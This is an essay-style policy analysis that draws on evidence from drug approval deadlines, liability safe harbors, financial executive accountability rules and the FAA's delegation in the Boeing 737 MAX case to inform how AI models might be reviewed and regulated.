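The 1992 law set a six-month deadline for reviewing priority drugs, those that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. The deadline for other drugs was 12 months until 1997 and 10 months afterward. The FDA had to meet these deadlines for 90% of applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs.

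*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Some drugs still waiting by then must have been harder cases, but that was also true before 1992, when approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. A reviewer who thought only of patients would have had no reason to slow down after a deadline passed.

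The researchers attribute this to how certain the penalty is for each kind of failure. A late decision is obvious and the agency soon loses fees, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does, and its consequences for the agency are uncertain.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hurried approvals led to more safety problems. They counted drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons or that received a boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label. The FDA disputed their data and published its own. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed some too.

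| | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Either problem, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Either problem, revised study | 15% | 5% |
| Withdrawals, FDA data | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| New boxed warnings, FDA data | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| Either problem, counted from the FDA's lists | 15% | 10% |

The FDA reported withdrawals and warnings separately and found neither difference statistically significant. The last row combines the FDA's two lists, counting each drug once, and shows 13 of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 23 of the 226 others. The two sides therefore agreed closely about the drugs approved near a deadline but disagreed about the others.

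The FDA's data do not rule out that the deadlines led to more safety problems. On the combined count, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points fewer problems among the hurried drugs to about 13 points more, which includes the 10-point gap in the revised study. The counts are also small enough for a single product to affect the comparison. Two of the ten boxed warnings among the hurried drugs were for two forms of the same antibiotic, Trovan. In the comparison group, 19 of the 23 drugs with problems had gone through two or three rounds of review, so longer review had not prevented those problems.

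Carpenter and colleagues examined the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs and controlling for the disease, the year and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The second figure is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32, because few drugs are withdrawn. The researchers suspect that reviewers cut short the last stages of review, when they consult outside experts and write the warnings. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they were rushing to finish labels.

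A 2017 *JAMA* study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 again found more safety problems among those approved near a deadline (reported in Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). But Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that reviewers generally couldn't have foreseen such problems from the information they had. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, was a co-author. Their conclusion would excuse the agency if it is right, which is a reason to check it carefully but not to reject it.

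Reviewers also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen and colleagues found that agencies in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea together issued 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. The agencies' formal time limits differ, and none has an official year-end quota as far as the researchers know. Drugs approved in December had more reported side effects, including deaths. The researchers suggest that officials like to finish pending work before the new year, and that they do so by approving drugs because the number of approvals is visible immediately and the harm is not. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but this rough figure leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

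Blame avoidance explains the sudden drop in approvals after a deadline better than desk-clearing does, because the law penalises missing the deadline. Carpenter's reputation theory also explains the drop. He told Harvard Magazine (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that investors, financial analysts and patient groups begin to weigh in as a deadline approaches, and that reputation is a very big incentive for agencies.

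The FDA's response to the 2008 study fits reputation seeking a little better than blame avoidance. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, insisted that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready", as CTV News reported in *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. An official who mainly wanted to escape blame might have said that Congress set the deadlines and left her no choice.

Some people who had asked for faster drug approval came to regret it. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who said "We have arrived in hell" after the faster process had let through toxic drugs without rigorous evidence that they worked. The activist did not mention deadlines, and the researchers accept that the deadlines' net effect may still have been good. Counts of safety problems rarely capture the benefit to patients who got an effective drug a year earlier.

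### Whether approval should protect the manufacturer

If the FDA has examined a product and allowed its sale, a manufacturer can argue that juries should not second-guess the decision. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument for some medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel's doctor had inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label, and it burst in Riegel's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full pre-market review. By eight votes to one, the court held that the 1976 device law stopped states from adding their own safety requirements to the FDA's, and that a jury verdict against the design or label would count as such a requirement. Patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's rules.

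Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion relied partly on the difference between visible and invisible victims. A jury sees the person a device injured, but the patients who benefited from the same design are not in court. That makes juries prone to giving visible harm too much weight, which is the error critics attribute to the FDA, but it doesn't show that the FDA avoids that error.

A year later, the court decided the opposite for drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinic had injected Diana Levine, a musician, with an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. The FDA had approved a label that warned of the danger without ruling out the method. By six votes to three, the court let her keep the damages she had won from Wyeth, the drug's maker. Congress had never passed a clause like the one for devices to cover prescription drugs, and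 FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for permission. The court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits could uncover dangers the agency had missed.

The two rulings rest on differences between statutes, not on evidence that device patients need lawsuits less than drug patients do. After *Riegel*, a patient hurt by the design of an approved device usually bears the loss, because patients generally can't sue the manufacturer over the design or the FDA over a mistaken approval. A drug company still has a financial reason after *Wyeth* to act on what it learns once a drug is approved.

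Michigan had already given drug companies broader protection than *Wyeth* did. Under a law that took effect in 1996, a company was not liable for a drug if the FDA had approved it and the company had kept to the approved label. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or withheld information that would have changed the FDA's decision. In 2004, a federal appeals court narrowed the second exception by holding that patients could use it only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another appeals court disagreed in a case about the diabetes drug Rezulin. The FDA had approved Rezulin at its six-month deadline in January 1997, and the drug left the market in 2000 because it damaged the liver. The Supreme Court split four to four over the Rezulin case in 2008, which left the disagreement unresolved. Michigan's legislature repealed the defence in 2023, after earlier attempts had failed.

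Michigan's law is a clear case of a safe harbor that shifts losses, because it could leave injured patients there without any compensation. It is a poor test of whether a safe harbor makes products more dangerous. Only about 3 percent of Americans live in Michigan, and companies sell the same drug with the same label in every state, so a company would be unlikely to cut its safety spending because one state had blocked lawsuits against it.

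The best evidence that liability can do damage comes from companies that supply materials to device makers. In the 1980s, a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with a material made from DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned very little from each implant. DuPont and other suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials for permanent implants. In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers that did not design or make the implant and that delivered what the contract specified.

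Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied this episode by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the surge in lawsuits. Implant patents fell sharply relative to the others, while patents in polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not decline significantly. Liability had therefore reduced innovation by companies that the lawsuits had not targeted, because they could no longer buy materials. This supports a narrow safe harbor for a supplier with little control over the final product, provided that somebody else can pay the victims, which was not the case for the Vitek patients. Patents also measure inventions rather than health, and some of the missing implants might have been as harmful as Vitek's.

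### How AI models differ from drugs and stents

The FDA approves a drug for specific diseases and doses. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions, but Grennan and Town note that the evidence for those uses tends to be weaker. A general AI model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may draft a letter, diagnose a rash and look for flaws in a hospital's network, so a reviewer can test for a few dangers but can't approve the model for everything people will do with it.

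Stent trials also measure outcomes patients care about, namely deaths, heart attacks and repeat operations, usually over 12 months. AI evaluators can measure how often an attack on a model succeeds, but nobody has established how many injuries follow from a given success rate. In Grennan and Town's model, extra testing stopped being worthwhile when trials were only a fifth as informative. It became much more valuable when doctors were twice as uncertain about the quality of new stents, raising the combined gains of patients and manufacturers by 10 to 13 percent. Reviewers of frontier models probably face weaker tests and greater uncertainty, so the stent figures can't show whether a long review would be worthwhile for AI.

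A stent stays the same after its trial, but a developer can change an AI model's behaviour, remove a safeguard or connect the model to new tools long after a reviewer has finished. The developer can also observe how people use the model and repair it remotely, which no stent maker can do. Grennan and Town found that if doctors could learn as much after a stent's release as from trials, at no extra cost, trials beyond those Europe requires would be unnecessary and total gains would rise by up to 18 percent. This supports earlier release and closer monitoring for AI models whose failures start small, but not for models whose first failure could be catastrophic.

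How much legal protection approval should bring also depends on whether a company can change its product after release. Medtronic needed the FDA's permission to make changes that affected the safety of its approved catheter, whereas Wyeth could strengthen its drug's warning without prior permission. An AI developer that can update its model at any time is much like Wyeth. If one approval protected it from lawsuits indefinitely, it would have less reason to fix flaws it discovered later.

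## Evidence from finance

Drug approval makes a government agency answerable for a product, while financial regulators have more often tried to make a named executive answerable. They have more than twenty years' experience of the results.

### Executives who certify their accounts

Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies, collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after accounting frauds, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, for each regular financial report, that it contains no material misstatement, that they have evaluated the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing errors, theft and fraud), and that they have told the board's audit committee about any serious weaknesses. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.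 Many executives ask their subordinates to sign similar statements first, which may reveal problems or may just spread the blame downwards.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that the quality of financial reporting seemed to have risen, but that research on the cause was weak. The number of companies correcting their past accounts jumped after 2002 and then fell as sharply. The later corrections involved smaller sums and more often fixed honest mistakes. Companies also made less use of accounting adjustments to flatter their profits, but they partly made up for this by changing real spending and production to hit their targets, which can hurt the business.

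Certification is especially hard to evaluate because it applied to every large company at once, leaving no comparable group without it. Stock exchanges tightened their own rules in the same period, investors had just learned to distrust company accounts, and the Act contained many other reforms, including a new regulator for auditors. Of two studies of how share prices moved when executives certified their accounts, only one found a reaction, and their methods differ too much to reconcile the results.

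The best comparisons concern section 404, under which an outside auditor must also vouch for a company's controls. Regulators postponed this requirement for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress later made the exemption permanent. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that threshold. Those above it reported their profits more cautiously in 2004, but their audit fees were 86 percent higher, or about $528,000 more for an average company worth $135 million. The share prices of small companies rose when regulators extended the deadline, so investors apparently thought the requirement cost these companies more than it was worth. These findings don't isolate the effect of the executives' signatures, because companies on both sides of the threshold had to provide them.

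Section 404 requires companies to disclose weaknesses in their controls but not to fix them. However, lenders and shareholders demanded higher returns from companies that admitted weaknesses, and the share of companies receiving an adverse opinion from their auditor fell from 16.9 percent in 2005 to 2.4 percent in 2010. Regulators made the auditors' test easier in 2007, which may explain part of the fall. A law requiring AI developers to publish their safety weaknesses would work the same way only if customers or investors cared about the disclosures.

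Critics had predicted that frightened executives would stop taking risks. American companies cut investment compared with British and Canadian ones, but Coates and Srinivasan cite a study by Albuquerque and Zhu in which small companies exempt from section 404 cut investment by a similar amount. The decline had also begun by 1999. Shareholder lawsuits increased until 2004 and then returned to their earlier level.

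The signature has not made convictions easy either. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, and prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. Five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud, but Scrushy blamed subordinates for hiding it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

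Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. The collapse forced Andersen's clients to hire new auditors, who had a strong incentive to expose what Andersen had missed. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), they estimate that only about a third of frauds come to light and that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. An earlier version of the paper put the yearly figure at 15 percent. Because so much fraud goes undetected, a fall in known cases could mean that executives are committing less fraud or hiding it better.

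### Bankers who arranged not to know

British taxpayers' cash outlay on rescuing banks after 2007 peaked at £133 billion. Parliament then appointed the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, made up of MPs and peers, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Changing banking for good* (2013), the commission concluded that senior bankers knew ignorance would protect them from punishment and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". Bankers who could not plead ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing. Both excuses worked, and by December 2013 regulators had fined only one senior banker over the crisis and had taken no action against any chief executive, according to a speech recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013).

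This is unusually direct evidence of blame avoidance, since the commission questioned bankers at length and drew a conclusion about their motives. That conclusion is still an inference, and the commission hedged it by calling the bankers' grasp of their own businesses "perhaps deliberately poor". Politicians also had reasons to blame bankers for a crisis that happened under rules politicians had set. But the commission criticised regulators too, and described governments as dazzled by the tax revenue from banks.

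Banks sold payment protection insurance (PPI) to millions of borrowers, many of whom did not need it or could never have claimed on it. The commission found that executives followed their own reading of the regulator's detailed rules and ignored the general duty to treat customers fairly, so that banks appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator. The regulator went along with this by accepting narrow conformity to rules as evidence of prudent conduct. An AI developer could treat a fixed list of safety tests as the banks treated those rules.

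### The Senior Managers Regime

The government accepted the commission's main recommendations within three weeks (Jennings-Mares, 2013, *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?*). This led to the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The Bank of England summarised the regime's principle in the commission's words: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

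The regime establishes in advance whom to hold responsible. Before an executive takes a senior post, the firm must get approval from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that the executive will answer for. A chief operating officer's statement might cover computer systems and outside suppliers. She can delegate the work but remains responsible for it. If the systems later fail in a way that breaks the rules, the regulator checks whose statement covered them and asks what that person did to prevent the failure. It can penalise her if she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

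The commission wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. In 2015, the government decided that regulators should instead have to prove that managers had not. A critic in the Lords, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015), said this watered the proposal down. The difference matters most when records are too thin to show what a manager did, because she would then lose under the commission's version and win under the government's. Either version gives her a reason to take precautions and to record them, and keeping the record may be easier than taking the precautions.

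An AI developer that relies on an outside assessment faces a choice much like one made at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that the bank had checked them properly. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023. Regulators had already fined the bank £48.65 million, but its owners bore that penalty.

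Such fines on individuals have been rare. This could mean that managers became more careful, or that regulators seldom looked or could seldom prove a case. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, a large majority of firms said the regime had improved behaviour, but this is weak evidence because they were answering their own regulator. Transparency Task Force's *Open Letter to the Dame Meg Hillier MP* (2025), written by campaigners who want to keep the regime, points out that finance has consistently been Britain's most fined industry and that shareholders bear most of the cost. This is a good argument for penalising individuals. It also suggests that nine years of the regime had not solved the problem, although fines also depend on how hard regulators look. Banks joined the regime nearly three years before insurers and almost four years before most other firms, so researchers could compare misconduct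 across these groups if they found a measure that did not depend on enforcement.

### Taking the certificate away

Firms must certify each year that employees below senior manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that several respondents to a consultation said the certificate had become a formality. Most of the 58 respondents supported taking the requirement out of statute, but many of them were firms that pay for it. The government now plans to remove it from statute, along with the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities, and let regulators decide what replaces them. Senior managers would remain accountable, but for some senior posts firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of seeking approval.

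The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) explains smaller changes that took effect from April 2026. In October, the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026), the FCA expects the whole package to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of what the regime costs them. The FCA also accepts that regulators may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports similar warnings from lawyers about the appointments that regulators would no longer approve.

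Banks have paid customers more than £38 billion in redress for PPI. The requirements cost £229.9 million a year, so they would be worth keeping if they prevented one scandal of that size every 165 years, counting all the redress as a loss to society. But redress moves money from banks to customers, so the net loss is smaller. If it were a tenth as large, the requirements would have to prevent one such scandal about every 17 years. Nobody knows whether they do, and the reform may make it harder to find out. For most staff, firms would have to report misconduct only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, so reported cases would fall even if behaviour stayed the same.

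The commission predicted in 2013 that measures adopted while memories were fresh would risk being weakened once memories faded and the economy improved. Weaver's theory would also predict this, because voters who have forgotten a loss no longer punish politicians for risking another. The government gives a different explanation that also fits the timing. It says that Parliament wrote detailed requirements into law when confidence in regulators was low, and that a decade of experience has shown which of them achieve little.

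AI may weaken the regime in a way the commission did not foresee. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that financial regulation assumes that the people it holds responsible can foresee and control risks. A bank's AI agent may act in ways that nobody at the bank expected, while the company that trained the underlying model keeps what it knows about the model's flaws confidential. The responsible manager would then really be as ignorant as the bankers of 2008 claimed to be. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend regulation to the companies that develop and adapt the model. Microsoft funded their research, although the proposal would impose new duties on companies like it.

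### A safe harbor for insiders who plan their trades

Executives often hold much of their wealth in their own company's shares and usually know things that other investors don't, so almost any sale can look like illegal insider trading. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave them a safe harbor, Rule 10b5-1. An executive who has no important inside information can adopt a written plan that fixes the amount, price and date of future trades, or a formula for them. If she learns bad news before a planned sale, she can still sell, because she decided to before she knew.

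The original rule let executives profit from inside information by cancelling planned trades. For example, an executive might plan to sell shares at today's price of $100, just before an announcement that is equally likely to move the price to $120 or $80. If she has to go through with the plan, she gets $100 either way. But the rule let her cancel, which was generally not insider trading because it involved no trade. If she learns that the news is good, she cancels and keeps shares worth $120. If it is bad, she lets the plan run and gets $100. She averages $110 by using inside information, and the rule protects every trade she makes. She could also break the rule's conditions by adopting a plan when she already knew of bad news, and hope that nobody could prove it.

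Alan Jagolinzer found signs of both in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009). Sales under plans tended to come after a company's shares had done well and before they did badly, and they earned better returns than sales by colleagues without plans. An early version of the study estimated that plan sales beat the market by about 6 percent over six months, compared with about 2 percent for the colleagues' sales. Insiders also tended to end their selling plans early when good news was on the way, and a substantial proportion of the plans he sampled began shortly before bad news. Share prices often fall back after a good run, which could make sales look well timed even when insiders had no private information, but the result held when Jagolinzer adjusted for past performance.

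The safe harbor therefore protected people whose trades looked more informed than those of their unprotected colleagues. That doesn't show that the rule increased insider trading overall, because executives who wanted to exploit inside information may have been the most likely to adopt plans and might otherwise have traded without them. Nor does it show that the SEC wanted to protect insiders, since the rule was partly an attempt to settle a disagreement among American courts about whether insider trading required using inside information or merely possessing it.

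The SEC tightened the conditions in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait 90 to 120 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, by which time most of what they knew should be public. They must certify that they have no important inside information, act in good faith throughout the plan, and generally use only one plan at a time. Companies must disclose when directors and officers adopt or end plans. The waiting period is probably the most valuable change, because it makes old information useless even to a dishonest executive. The certification mainly makes it harder to claim an innocent mistake. An AI safe harbor could likewise require something that lowers the risk by itself, such as a gradual release, as well as a developer's statement of good faith.

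### Reports that bury the useful ones

American banks must report transactions they suspect are money laundering to the government. A bank that misses a case can face a heavy penalty, but a needless report costs it almost nothing. Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how larger penalties can leave the government with less information. Banks respond by reporting transactions they consider less and less suspicious, so investigators can't tell which reports deserve their time.

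In an illustrative example, a bank has 100 very suspicious transfers, of which 40 percent are laundering, and 1,900 slightly odd ones, of which 1 percent are. Each report costs the bank 100 to prepare. If the fine for a missed case is 2,000 and the authorities always discover the mistake, reporting is worthwhile when the chance of laundering exceeds 100/2,000, or 5 percent. The bank therefore reports only the 100 very suspicious transfers. Investigators have time to examine all 100 reports, and they find 40 cases of laundering.

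Suppose the government raises the fine to 20,000. The threshold falls to 0.5 percent, and the bank reports all 2,000 transfers, which include 59 cases of laundering. If the reports look alike, investigators who pick 100 at random will find about three. The bank has sent twenty times as many reports and is safe from any fine, but the government catches less than a tenth as many launderers. With no fine at all, the bank would report nothing, so the best fine is somewhere in between. Takáts also suggests charging banks for each report. In the example, a fee of 200 would raise the threshold under the higher fine to 300/20,000, or 1.5 percent, and the bank would again report only the very suspicious transfers.

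The American figures fit the theory. Penalties for missed cases rose, especially after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and reports from banks and similar institutions grew from about 204,000 in 2001 to about 523,000 in 2005. Prosecutions for money laundering fell, although Takáts found no sign that laundering had declined. In 2005, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports warned banks about "defensive filing". But prosecutions may have fallen because federal agents moved to counterterrorism after September 2001.

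The theory also depends on investigators being unable to sort the reports. But investigators can search them by computer, and a report that seemed trivial when the bank filed it may help years later when the same name turns up in another case. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, the median bank said law enforcement had followed up on about 4 percent of its reports. This figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Rules that require developers to report AI incidents could create the same incentive to over-report if they punish developers for omitting incidents but not for reporting trivial ones. Requiring developers to estimate how serious each incident is would help preserve the information that the banks in Takáts's model fail to pass on, provided that developers had no reason to give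 every incident the same score.

### Credit ratings written into law

A credit rating is a private agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. American regulators began to rely on ratings in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds rated speculative in the agencies' manuals. By 2008, ratings helped to determine what money market funds could buy and how much capital banks and insurers needed. An American bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A securities backed by similar loans. A high rating was therefore worth money to a bank even if the bank did not believe it.

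The companies that issued the securities usually paid for the ratings. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that ratings had acquired an unwarranted status because they gave regulators in particular a "convenient shorthand" for risk. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it had rated triple-A in 2006. Losses were smaller than the downgrades suggest, since most triple-A mortgage securities repaid nearly all of what they owed. But banks held so little capital against these securities that even modest losses, or the fear of them, could be dangerous. Officials could also point to the ratings when a bank's investments failed. Whether they adopted ratings for that reason is much less clear, because a small agency would want a cheap, ready-made measure of risk anyway.

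Congress ordered federal agencies in 2010 to remove credit ratings from their rules. State insurance regulators had already started to replace ratings of mortgage securities with estimates of expected losses bought from the asset managers PIMCO and BlackRock. The regulators therefore still relied on the judgement of outside experts. The new rules also dropped the requirement to hold extra capital against unexpected losses on these securities. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi (2022) found that insurers then became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded assets. The effect of removing ratings is hard to assess from this finding, because the lower capital requirement could explain the insurers' behaviour by itself.

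The same law tried to make the agencies answer for their opinions by repealing a rule that had shielded them from liability as experts when a company quoted their ratings in the documents for a bond sale. The agencies immediately refused to let companies quote them. Another rule required ratings in the documents for publicly offered asset-backed bonds, so sales of those bonds halted, and the SEC stopped enforcing the requirement within days. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) studied ratings of ordinary corporate bonds before and after the law and found no improvement in accuracy. The agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades were less informative to investors. The agencies may have been reacting to the crisis as well as to the law, but they behaved as a reviewer would under the earlier model of a regulator that fears one error more than the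 other. A legislature that makes AI auditors liable for missed dangers should expect some to refuse the work and others to fail more models without finding more of the real dangers.

### When bankers' own wealth was at risk

Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) provide better evidence that personal liability changes conduct. They studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose their personal wealth if their bank failed. New laws had put a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two otherwise similar bankers could therefore have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

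Banks run by men who had married after the change borrowed more and broke lending rules more often. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effect was strongest where the wife had brought a lot of wealth to the marriage, as one would expect if liability was the cause. The researchers found no sign that the protected bankers' greater risk-taking had raised investment in their counties, so the other bankers' caution did not obviously hurt the local economy.

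Those bankers could not save their houses by keeping good records. A British senior manager can escape a penalty by showing that she took reasonable steps, and an American executive can escape prison if prosecutors fail to prove what he knew. Both protections are fair to innocent people, but they also make records valuable to people who did something wrong. Deferred pay is a compromise, because an executive can lose it without proof of personal fault. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted banks to hold back much of their senior executives' pay for up to ten years and to be able to cancel it if the business did badly. British regulators introduced a milder version and in 2025 cut the period for senior bankers to four years. For an AI developer, the right period would depend on how long a model's dangers take to appear.

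## Evidence from aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-made aircraft design before the aircraft go on sale. As American law allows, it delegates much of that work to manufacturers' employees, including engineers, who act on its behalf. British banking rules instead make a named executive answer to the regulator. Aviation also has a safe harbor for pilots who report their mistakes and another for the makers of old aircraft, so it offers evidence on both delegation and protection.

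### Engineers who act for the regulator

An aircraft maker must show that a new design meets a long list of safety standards. For each standard, someone must review the analysis or test and decide whether the design passes. The FAA has delegated such decisions to qualified people in industry for more than 50 years. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the agency has too few staff to do everything itself and that a manufacturer's engineers know the product best. The FAA is supposed to keep the novel and dangerous items and delegate the familiar ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

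The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system it created in 2005, the FAA authorises the company instead, and the company appoints and manages the engineers. Boeing had about 1,500 of these representatives. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 62 representatives. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old one had a check the new one lacked, because representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

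The FAA made the change partly to spare its experts a stream of questions from individual designees, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that the agency wanted someone else to blame for a crash. While the FAA was delegating, from 2010 to 2018, American airlines operated more than ten million flights a year, and only one passenger died in an accident in that whole period. Delegation alone therefore can't be enough to make flying dangerous.

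### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus. The MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. False readings also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

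At first, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. Safety documents about MCAS were among the items it first kept and later delegated.

Boeing's representatives knew several things that the FAA did not, including what happened in a 2012 simulator test. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, while FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", a word the FAA reserves for failures likely to kill several people. Boeing recorded the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Four of the representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

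In December 2015, one representative asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Six months later, the same engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. These two faults later brought down both aircraft. Boeing made small adjustments instead of redesigning the system, and the minutes recorded "no real requirement violation". Delegation had given a well-informed person the chance to spot the faults, but that person's knowledge stayed inside the company.

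The people who signed did not always know what they were approving. In March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved a change that gave MCAS more power at low speed. The House committee concluded that Teal did so without fully understanding the system. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of MCAS's added power until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

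Boeing's records show motive unusually clearly. At a 2013 meeting, employees planned to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. The employees wanted to save money and avoid extra training, which is a different aim from escaping blame after a crash.

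Democratic staff wrote the House report, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was recertifying the aircraft.

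It is harder to say whether the FAA would have prevented the crashes if it had done the work itself. An international panel of regulators thought, with the benefit of hindsight, that FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. But FAA managers had overruled their own experts on other Boeing designs, including lightning protection on the 787, so keeping more tasks in the agency might have moved the disagreement there without changing the result.

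### Who took the blame

Some commentators initially blamed the pilots. The Lion Air captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, but Boeing had not told him that MCAS existed. Critics could point out that the same aircraft had landed safely with the same fault the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit had told that crew which switches to use. Boeing's safety analysis had counted on pilots to correct the problem within seconds, which made them likely to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

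Prosecutors charged one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. They accused him of deceiving the agency to save Boeing money. In 2016 he had written to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. As in Richard Scrushy's case at HealthSouth, having a person's name on the document did not prove what that person knew.

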